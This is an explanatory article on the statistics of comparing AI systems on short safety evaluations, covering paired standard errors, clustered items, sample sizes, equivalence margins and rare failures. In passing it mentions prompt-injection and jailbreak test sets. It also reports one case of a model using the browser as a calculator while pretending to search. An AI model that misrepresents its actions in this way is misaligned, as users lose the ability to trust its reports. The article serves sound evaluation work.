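# Comparing frontier AI systems on short safety evaluations: when a small difference in scores means something

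## What is compared, and why a small difference is hard to read

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does something unsafe, such as helping with a request to make a weapon, obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or deleting files nobody asked it to delete. Developers run these tests before they release a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time), and government institutes and outside firms run their own. Readers mostly see the results as percentages, side by side for two or more systems and often only a few points apart. Many of the tests have between a few dozen and a few hundred questions. With so few questions, a gap of a few points may reflect a real difference in safety, but it may also come from chance or from a detail of how the testers ran the test.

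### From a request to a failure rate

Evaluators give a system a set of items, each of which is a question, request or task. The system includes the trained model, its settings, tools and safeguards, and its harness, which is the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. If the system is an agent, which works through a task in many steps, its response to an item may be a long record of actions. A judge then decides whether each response counts as a failure. Some judges are people, some are simple programs, and many are now language models that follow a rubric, a written set of marking criteria. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of items.

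We count the harness as part of the system because it can matter more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for simulated office work in which a careless agent could make unauthorized payments or leak data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%, and the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 5.

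### Why the tests are short

Good items are expensive to write because a question about virology or network intrusion needs an author who knows the field, and so does its rubric. Human grading is also expensive, and the research institute RAND lists it among the usual bottlenecks in testing language models on open-ended tasks. Testing agents adds running time. Testing ten systems on 100 tasks, with three tries per task, produces 3,000 runs, and a person or a program has to grade each one.

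Tuning can also use up items. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that used to be the network of AI safety institutes, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It deals mainly with capability tests, but most of its advice also applies to safety evaluations. It recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best out of a model do so on separate items. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the set for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported score. With a set of 150 items, that leaves 30 to 45 for the reported score.

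Recent evaluations are similarly small. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, has 100 tasks. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tests a safety method on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with three generated answers to each. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 attacks on agents, derived from only 47 original tasks. Two attacks on the same task may well succeed or fail together, and if they do, the 155 attacks provide less information than 155 unrelated ones would.

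### Two systems and 150 requests

In the invented example used throughout, systems A and B each answer the same 150 harmful requests once. A response counts as a failure if it gives the harmful help requested.

| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| A does not fail | 10 | 131 | 141 |
| Total | 15 | 135 | 150 |

A fails on 9 of the 150 requests (6%) and B on 15 (10%), so B fails two-thirds more often than A. In the table, the two systems have the same result on 136 requests. The whole gap comes from the other 14, the discordant items, on which one system fails and the other does not. B fails on 10 of these and A on 4. If A had failed instead of B on three of those 10, each system would have failed on seven discordant items and there would be no gap.

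Several things could have produced the 4 points, alone or together.

1. B may really be less safe, in the sense that it would fail more often over all requests of this kind.
2. The choice of items may have favoured A. Another 150 requests from the same writers might have included fewer that B handles badly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this as the luck of the draw from a "question universe". The name for it here is item noise; some papers call it data noise.
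3. The answers may have fallen well for A. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal on Monday and get help on Tuesday. Setting the temperature (the control for that randomness) to zero does not fully stop this, because the way a provider groups requests on its servers can also alter the output. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds randomness in the hardware and in the environment where an agent works. This is answer noise, or prediction noise in some papers.
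4. The judge may have made mistakes, and more of them against B. Even a judge that never misreads a response needs rules for the awkward cases. In four of the configurations in *ShellBench*, between 10.2 and 18.9% of runs left no files at all. Somebody has to decide whether an agent that produced nothing was safe, and with that many empty runs the decision could move a failure rate by far more than 4 points.
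5. The harnesses may have been unequal. Perhaps B had more attempts, or only A ran behind a filter. Some inequality is deliberate: the International Network wants identical graders and rubrics for every model in a comparison, but accepts different prompts where the aim is to see each model at its best. Some of it is plain error. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after publication because of a misconfiguration.

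Item noise and answer noise shrink as the test grows, but a judge's bias against B shifts the result by about the same amount on 15,000 items as on 150. Seryakov, in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, calls this systematic uncertainty, a term from his earlier work in particle physics for a bias hidden in the design of the experiment. He complains that AI papers often leave it out, and no formula for an error bar accounts for it.

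### The statistical terms, and how people misread them

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For A's 6%, the usual formula gives about 2 percentage points. Errors larger than one standard error occur about a third of the time, and the standard error does not cover systematic error. The precision of a figure such as the 98.76% (± 0.29%) rate of harmless responses in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* depends on whether the ± is a standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formula suits tests with thousands of items but fails on small ones.

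A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value at a known rate. If evaluators repeatedly computed 95% intervals, with every assumption correct, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call that share the coverage. A common misreading is that the particular interval reported has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this among 25 such errors in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret these statistics, reports that a high proportion still overstate the certainty. A credible interval does have this kind of probability, but computing one also requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value was before the data came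 in.

A second mistake, which matters more for comparing systems, is to conclude that a difference could be chance because the two intervals overlap. Judging the difference requires estimating it directly. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis being tested, usually "no difference", and all the other assumptions were true. If systems A and B in the table were equally safe, each discordant item would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 14 tosses split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time, so p = 0.18. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this difference is not significant.

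The calculation assumed that A and B are equally safe, so the 18% is not the probability that they are. The result also doesn't show that the systems are the same. The observed gap is 4 points, so a true gap of 8 would fit these data about as well as a true gap of zero. Published results can be misread in the same way. OpenAI writes that Astra's lower score on hateful image requests "is not statistically significant". A real decline is still possible, and only an interval for the decline could narrow down its size.

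Power is the probability, calculated before a test, that it will detect a true difference of a given size. If a test has 90% power, it will miss a true difference of that size 10% of the time. When such a test finds nothing, people often misread the 10% as the chance that a real difference was missed. Power is more useful for setting expectations. Suppose B really is worse and two laboratories run independent tests with 80% power each. Greenland and colleagues calculate that both tests would detect the difference 64% of the time, and that only one would detect it 32% of the time, so the results would often appear to contradict each other even though both tests were sound.

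### These 150 requests, or all requests like them

All the later calculations depend on whether the claim is about the fixed-set score, which covers exactly these 150 requests, or the population score, which covers all requests of the kind these came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report* on that publication notes that two systems can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the population.

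Suppose that A and B each answered a given request the same way every time and that the judge made no mistakes. The fixed-set gap would be exactly 4 points, with no error bar, and B would be worse on these requests. The population gap would still be uncertain, because the 150 requests are one of many samples that could have been drawn. Item noise therefore affects only population claims, while answer noise and judge error affect both population and fixed-set claims.

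Researchers make both choices. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, treats its percentages as exact measurements on 684 safety-critical moments and gives no error bars for individual models. That is defensible for a claim about those moments, but unless the models answer identically on every try, the figures are exact only for one run, and a rerun could give slightly different ones. The study wisely avoids basing its conclusions on small gaps between neighbouring models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) makes the other choice in testing 34 models on 200 medical questions. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recalculates every model's rates on that draw, and does this 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the scores would change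 with other questions. Each draw is the same for all the models, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Whether the fixed-set or the population question is the right one depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know whether 150 known attacks still work on a patched model has a fixed-set question. A hospital or a bank choosing between A and B has a population question, since its users will not send those 150 requests. Most readers of a safety comparison probably have a population question too, and Anthropic argues that the average over all possible questions is what evaluators should care about in general.

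### Safety items are rarely a random sample

The statistics of a population score assume that the items are drawn at random, or nearly so, but safety items seldom are. OpenAI built its main set of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Its factual-accuracy test consists of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. Attacking programs instructed to defeat past GPT models wrote OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals).

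Selecting difficult prompts makes sense because a random sample of ordinary traffic would contain few dangerous requests, and nearly every system would pass. But besides raising every system's failure rate, the selection can bias the comparison against the older model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all requests, but their failures are unrelated. If both were tested again on 150 requests that the older model had failed, and answers never varied, the older model would fail on all 150 and the newer one on about 15, although they are equally safe over all requests. OpenAI acknowledges this effect and describes the lower refusal rates of its earlier models as expected. It also took half the jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it had not used to make training data. That is a sensible check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but the prompts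 were still aimed at older models.

If the 150 requests in the running example came from a list of B's past failures, a 4-point gap would be no reason to prefer A. Even without that bias, "all requests like them" can only mean requests that the same writers, using the same filters, might have produced, and the result may not hold for others. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and found no evidence that the benchmarks rank the models alike. Their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). A high p-value does not prove that the rankings are unrelated, and four benchmarks are not many, but the result gives no reason to assume that an advantage on one kind of request carries over to another.

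## Sampling theory: standard errors, shared items and the size of test needed

Even if the 150 requests in the running example are a fair sample of the requests a reader cares about, chance could have produced the 4-point gap. Sampling theory gives a way to estimate how large such an error is likely to be. Several recent papers on AI evaluation take their formulas from Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic published in November 2024. Survey researchers and economists had used these statistics for decades before Miller adapted them to tests of language models.

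### The error in one score

In Miller's framework, each item has its own failure probability for a given system, which is the share of tries the system would fail if it answered that item endlessly. The test records one try per item, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The variance of this result (its mean squared distance from the average) is the sum of item noise, here the variance of the failure probabilities across items, and answer noise, the average variance of a single try at an item. Dividing that sum by the number of items, n, gives the variance of the whole score, and the standard error is its square root.

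For pass-or-fail items with one answer each, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, so

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 150), or 1.9 percentage points, for A and 2.4 for B. The result is the same whether A would fail on the same nine requests every time or would fail on any request 6% of the time. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a single run, although they would learn much more by repeating the requests in the second case.

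A 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which the average of many independent results approximately follows. With only nine failures, that approximation is already unreliable.

### The gap between two systems

If A and B had answered different requests, their errors would be independent and their variances would add. The standard error of the gap would be √(1.94² + 2.45²), or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from −2.1 to 10.1 points.

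But A and B answered the same requests. If the batch happened to contain many hard ones, both scores suffered, and the shared part of the bad luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference item by item and treating the 150 differences as a single set of scores. The variance of a difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is larger the more the two systems fail on the same items. In the example, the difference is +1 on the 10 requests where only B fails, −1 on the 4 where only A fails, and 0 on the other 136. The mean is 0.04 and the variance about 0.092, so the standard error is √(0.092 / 150), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval now runs from about −0.9 to 8.9.

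Pairing required no extra runs. The correlation between A's and B's results is 0.38, and pairing removes 37% of the variance. Without pairing, each system would have needed about 240 requests for the same precision. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends pairing as extra power "for free". The gain depends on the systems tending to fail the same items. Two systems with very different safeguards might each fail mostly where the other succeeds, and then the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but still the right one to use.

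When the gap on pass-or-fail items is small, the paired standard error is roughly the square root of the number of discordant items, divided by n. Here √14 / 150 gives 2.5 points again. Checking a published comparison this way requires the number of discordant items, which can't be calculated from the two failure rates alone. With 9 and 15 failures, it could be anywhere from 6 to 24, giving a standard error between about 1.6 and 3.3 points. The 4-point gap would be statistically significant at the low end, where B fails every item that A fails and six more, but far from significant at the high end.

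In the example as it stands, the gap is 1.6 standard errors, which gives p = 0.11 under the normal distribution. The coin-toss calculation on the same 14 items gave p = 0.18 and is more reliable when the counts are this small.

### Items that come in families

All of this assumes that items are independent, but safety testers often write related items on purpose. They may reword or translate one harmful request or, as in SkillSafetyBench, build several attacks on one task. Statisticians call a group of such items a cluster.

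The ordinary formula squares each item's deviation from the mean and adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster first and squares the totals:

clustered variance = (1/n²) × the sum, over all clusters, of (total deviation in the cluster)².

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so the standard error grows if they mostly have the same sign. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. To compare two systems, evaluators apply the formula to the item-by-item differences between their scores.

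Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the DROP questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent ones.

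When clusters are of equal size, a simpler rule gives the same answer. The variance grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. Suppose that the 150 requests were 30 basic requests in five versions each, with ρ = 0.5 for the differences between A and B. The design effect would be 3, the standard error would rise from 2.5 to 4.3 points, and the interval would run from −4.4 to 12.4. The 150 requests would be worth 50. Writing more versions would soon stop helping, because 30 basic requests at this ρ can never be worth more than 30 / 0.5 = 60 independent ones.

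Even a small intraclass correlation (ρ) matters if the clusters are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 academic subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap with 80% power. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects. When Kotawala treated the subjects as clusters, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the test has. The correlation was 0.036, but with about 860 questions per subject it produced a design effect of 31.5.

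Whether subjects should count as clusters is debatable. The larger figure is right if the aim is to learn which model would do better on a new set of subjects, but far too pessimistic if only these 14 matter. Kotawala calls the exercise a sensitivity analysis, and the results do depend on the choice of clusters. The test was too small for four of the nine neighbouring pairs with no clustering, six with subjects as clusters, and all nine with clusters by difficulty.

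*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) proposes counting only groupings that would change if the testers assembled the test again. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty, and the design effect predicted the spread of scores fairly well. However, the extra spread came from changes in the mix of groups, and it disappeared when Qiu held the mix fixed. By this rule, variants of one harmful request form a cluster, but "cyber" and "biology" do not if every edition of the test would contain both in the same proportions.

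### Choosing the number of sources

A 100-item test can draw its items from 100 sources or from 10, and Qiu used real results to check whether testers can predict how that choice affects the precision of the score. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, each template produces many variants. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer them and then repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from the results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test used ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right score only 51% of the time.

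Pilot data on 15 other source questions predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to about 16%. The simple design effect, with ρ = 0.74, gives only 2.77 because the 100-template tests included much of the available pool, and samples that include most of a pool vary less than the simple rule assumes.

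Tasks from the same source can also be much less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and ρ within a repository was only about 0.04. But 40 tasks from two repositories were still worth only about 26 tasks picked at random. The pilot needed no new runs because developers had already published their task-level results. Results from ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from two or more repositories.

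A safety team that keeps its item-level results from earlier models could plan in the same way. However, Qiu tested no safety items and planned for the precision of one system's score. Comparing A and B requires the ρ of their differences, which can be smaller or larger than the ρ of either score. ρ also varied widely between systems on SWE-bench, from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value from last year's models is only a rough guide to this year's.

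### When there are very few sources

With only a handful of sources, the clustered formula becomes unreliable. It estimates the variation between sources from those few, and the estimate is too low on average. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, show that the relative bias of the standard estimators is of the order of 1/G, where G is the number of clusters. When the formula above is applied to a plain average over clusters of equal size, the bias is exactly 1/G, so with five sources the estimated variance is, on average, a fifth too small.

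The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, so economists usually replace it with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five sources and 2.26 for ten. Together, the two corrections make the interval 58% wider with five sources and 22% wider with ten. Pesaran and Xie propose a better bias correction that leaves an error of order 1/G². They warn that it also needs a reasonable number of clusters, since with very few it can produce a negative variance estimate.

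MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that "there is no magic number" for how many clusters (here, sources) are enough. Twenty can be enough in very favourable cases, but 200 are too few in bad ones, which are often those where one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest. MacKinnon and colleagues reckon that a sample with five large clusters and 15 tiny ones effectively has five. A safety test with 100 variants of one famous jailbreak and 50 other prompts would have the same weakness.

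MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. Its common form creates thousands of artificial datasets by randomly flipping the sign of all the deviations in a cluster together, then compares the real result with the artificial ones. With five sources as the clusters, there are only 32 ways to choose the signs. The real result and its mirror image are two of them, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the gap. Resampling whole sources is also unreliable when there are so few. When Qiu did this on SWE-bench, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval by the design effect from earlier submissions restored coverage to 94 or 95%, because those submissions contained information about other repositories that the test lacked.

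### Asking the same question again

Testers who can't write more requests can still put each request to the systems several times. With K answers per item, Miller's formula for the variance of the score becomes

( item noise + answer noise / K ) / n.

Extra answers per item shrink only the second term, answer noise. Suppose the items' failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Item noise is then 1/12 and answer noise is 1/6. A second answer per item cuts their sum from 1/4 to 1/6. Unlimited answers would cut it to 1/12, which leaves the standard error at 58% of its size with one answer per item.

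Repeated running helps less on some tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They tested only one kind of task, at one fairly low temperature, 0.3. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to the items, so a budget for that test should go to new items until they run out.

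Repeating requests may or may not improve precision on safety tests with low failure rates. If A's nine failures are on requests it fails every time, repeating them adds no information. But if A has a 6% chance of failing any request, running an old request again is as informative as running a new one. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs per item are enough for a usable estimate of the two kinds of noise, and on their benchmark they consider getting that estimate a better reason to repeat items than the gain in precision.

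They also derive the best number of answers per item for a given budget:

√( (answer noise / item noise) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer) ).

On their benchmark, if an item costs 100 times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per item is about five. Expert-written safety items may well be that expensive. But if a person has to grade every answer, each answer costs more and the best number falls.

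A common mistake is to count every answer as a separate item. Suppose A and B each answered the 150 requests five times and never changed a verdict. Pooling the 750 results would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.5, and an interval from 1.8 to 6.2, which excludes zero even though the repeats added no information. The remedy is to average each item's answers first and calculate the standard error from the 150 averages. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about exactly those 99 problems, which item noise does not affect, it was about twice as wide as necessary.

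Miller advises against lowering the temperature to stop the answers varying. At a temperature of zero, each item's failure probability moves to 0 or 1. Suppose that, among the evenly spread items, those with a probability above one half become certain failures and the rest certain passes. Answer noise falls from 1/6 to zero, but item noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as it was with one answer per item, but repeating the items can no longer reduce it.

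Changing the temperature also changes the system under test. A system that helps with each harmful request on 6% of tries at its normal temperature might refuse them all at temperature zero. Its measured failure rate would be 0%, but users at the normal temperature would still get help on 6% of tries.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, testers can use the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. This removes the noise from sampling answers without changing the temperature, but it's of little use for the free-text responses in most tests of harmful requests.

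### How many items a test needs

The same formulas give the size of test needed to detect a given gap. Let σ² be the variance of the item-by-item difference, so that the standard error of the gap is σ/√n. An observed gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the observed gap below the line half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true gap, δ, must therefore be 2.80 σ/√n, and solving for n gives

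n = 7.85 × σ² / δ².

For failure rates of 6% and 10%, δ is 0.04. The table shows what the formula gives under different assumptions.

| Design | σ² | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each system | 0.146 | about 720 per system |
| Shared items, discordant as often as in the example (9.3%) | 0.092 | about 450 |
| Shared items, as few discordant as possible (4%) | 0.038 | about 190 |
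| As in the example, but with 90% power | 0.092 | about 600 |
| As in the example, in families of five with ρ = 0.5 | 0.092 | about 1,350 |

A test with 150 shared requests is therefore a third of the size needed. Its power to detect a true gap of 4 points is about 37%, and the smallest gap it can detect with 80% power is about 7 points. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of requests needed, so detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,800. The figure of 190 is rough, since it implies only seven or eight discordant items, but it shows how strongly the required size depends on the guess about discordance. Earlier results for similar systems are the obvious basis for that guess.

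Kotawala applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons between five small open models on four public tests. The unpaired formula required more items in every comparison, by a median factor of 2.15, compared with 1.6 for A and B. The tests were too small to detect any gap of 2 points or less, but large enough to detect every gap above 5 points. Kotawala mistakenly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, although it subtracts the covariance. The comparison between paired and unpaired designs is still sound.

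Kotawala also describes an error that can arise when people adapt an unpaired sample-size calculator by multiplying its output by one minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct size is 1,028 shared items, but this shortcut can give 515. That happens when the starting figure, here 736, accounts for the noise of only one system. Kotawala lists G*Power and R's pwr package among the tools that lead to the error. A calculator for two independent groups should return about 1,470 items per group in this case. Users can avoid the error by checking which quantity their tool reports, or by putting the variance of the difference directly into the formula.

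Miller's own worked example contains a slip. It asks how many questions a test needs to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, and gives σ² as 1/9 and the answer as 969. The stated conditions are a variance of 1/12 for each model's question-level scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. They imply

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12,

and so about 727 questions. The same 1/9 appears in a second example, in which 198 questions and ten answers per question instead of one reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8.

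The slip overstates the number of questions needed, but Miller also sets answer noise to zero in the first example, which understates it by much more. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. With the answer noise from the second example, 1/6 for each model, and one answer per question, σ² becomes 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions.

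## Sampling theory: rare failures and claims that two systems are equally safe

A test with 150 requests would usually miss a true 4-point gap between A and B, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that they are equally safe. Accepting that result as evidence of equal safety would also reward weak testing, since a developer can make a significant difference less likely by using fewer requests.

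In a very large evaluation, by contrast, even an effect far too small to matter comes out as statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, is large enough for this to happen, with more than 11,000 paired trials. A claim of equal safety therefore needs a different kind of statistical test, whatever the number of items.

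### Non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that the two systems are the same, whereas a non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that one is worse than the other by at least some margin. To test the second hypothesis, evaluators choose the margin before they see any results, calculate the confidence interval for the gap, and reject the hypothesis if even the worst gap in the interval is smaller than the margin.

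Suppose a developer wants to replace B with A and would accept A if its failure rate is less than 2 points above B's. The observed difference in failure rates, A minus B, is −4 points, with a paired 95% interval from −8.9 to +0.9. The upper limit is below +2, so A is non-inferior to B at a 2-point margin. The interval also includes zero, so the two could be equally safe, and A is not significantly safer than B. Both findings can hold because showing non-inferiority doesn't require showing that A is safer.

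The reverse claim fails because B's failure rate could be as much as 8.9 points above A's. B would pass only if the margin were about 9 points or more.

A passed with so few items because it did better in the sample. If each system had failed seven requests that the other passed, the gap would have been zero and the upper limit +4.9 points, well outside the margin. A test needs about 1,830 shared items to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin when two systems are equally safe and disagree on 9.3% of items, the rate at which A and B disagree.

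### Equivalence

Sometimes a change in either direction matters, for example when a developer moves a model to cheaper hardware and wants to confirm that it still behaves the same way. An equivalence test then has to rule out both a large increase and a large decrease in the failure rate. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. For a margin of 5 points, the first test's null hypothesis is that the gap is +5 or more, and the second's is that it is −5 or less. Evaluators may claim equivalence only if they can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level.

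For A and B, the upper test rejects easily (p = 0.0001), but the lower test does not reject (p = 0.34), because a true gap of −5 could easily have produced the observed −4. Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at its own end. It runs from −8.1 to +0.1, extending below −5, so the data do not show that A and B are equivalent within 5 points.

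Short tests can rarely show that two systems are equally safe. Even if A and B were equally safe, a test of 150 requests would demonstrate that they are equivalent to within 5 points only about three times in ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 320 requests, or about 2,000 for a 2-point margin.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applies TOST to a technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were capability tests with an observed difference of exactly zero, where scores were at the ceiling and the usual interval formula does not work.

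### Choosing the margin

With a wide enough margin, almost any two systems count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points, which matches the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but A and B would also count as equivalent under it, even though the data are compatible with B failing more than twice as often as A.

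A safety margin should be based on the harm it would allow. If users send 100,000 requests of this kind a month, a 2-point margin accepts up to 2,000 additional harmful answers a month. A developer can calculate the margin by dividing the number of extra harmful answers that would change its decision by the expected number of requests. For severe harms, the result can easily be far below one point, which is too small for a test of a few hundred items to establish. The same margin also allows a larger relative increase when the starting failure rate is lower. Adding two points to a 6% rate means a third more failures, while adding them to a 0.1% rate means 21 times as many.

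*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares harnesses on safety benchmarks and uses an equivalence margin of 2 points, on the grounds that this is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. Overall, one harness, ReAct, made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017) that was within 2 points, so a result can be both statistically significant and equivalent.

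Fixing the margin in advance matters because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that just contains it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, reports equivalence within 7 points, but a reviewer suggested that margin after the results were known, and the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory. When nobody has fixed a margin, evaluators can report the smallest one that the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this, as does Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. For A and B, the smallest margin is 8.1 points, and readers can judge whether that is close enough.

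A developer should also keep the reference system fixed. If each new release's failure rate only has to be within 2 points of the previous one's, five releases in a row could pass while the failure rate rises by almost 10 points.

### When a system never fails

Suppose that a third system answered the 150 requests without a single failure. The standard formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the true failure rate were certainly zero. The probability of a clean result gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is p and the items are independent, a system passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

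(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 2.0%.

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for any test of reasonable size, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the 150 requests were 30 basic requests in five versions each, and gave only as much information as 50 independent requests, the bound would be 5.8%.

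Two systems that both pass all 150 requests could still have different failure rates. At a 5% error rate, the upper bound on how often only the first system fails is 2.0%, so its failure rate could be up to 2.0 points higher than the second's. The paired standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty. It is zero when there are no discordant items, which would imply equivalence at any margin. Two perfect scores are therefore just enough to show non-inferiority at a margin of 2 points. At the stricter 2.5% error rate, which corresponds to a 95% interval, the bound is 2.4 points, so they are not enough.

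If a failure occurs once in 1,000 requests, a test of 150 items has an 86% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 items per system if the systems answer different items. Giving both systems the same items could reduce this to about 780 if the safer system failed only where the other one did.

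Developers with access to real conversations can use them to test a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still be missing from a sample of a million about 90% of the time. At this scale, though, chance is often a smaller problem than a lack of realism. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

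### Sampling rare failures more efficiently

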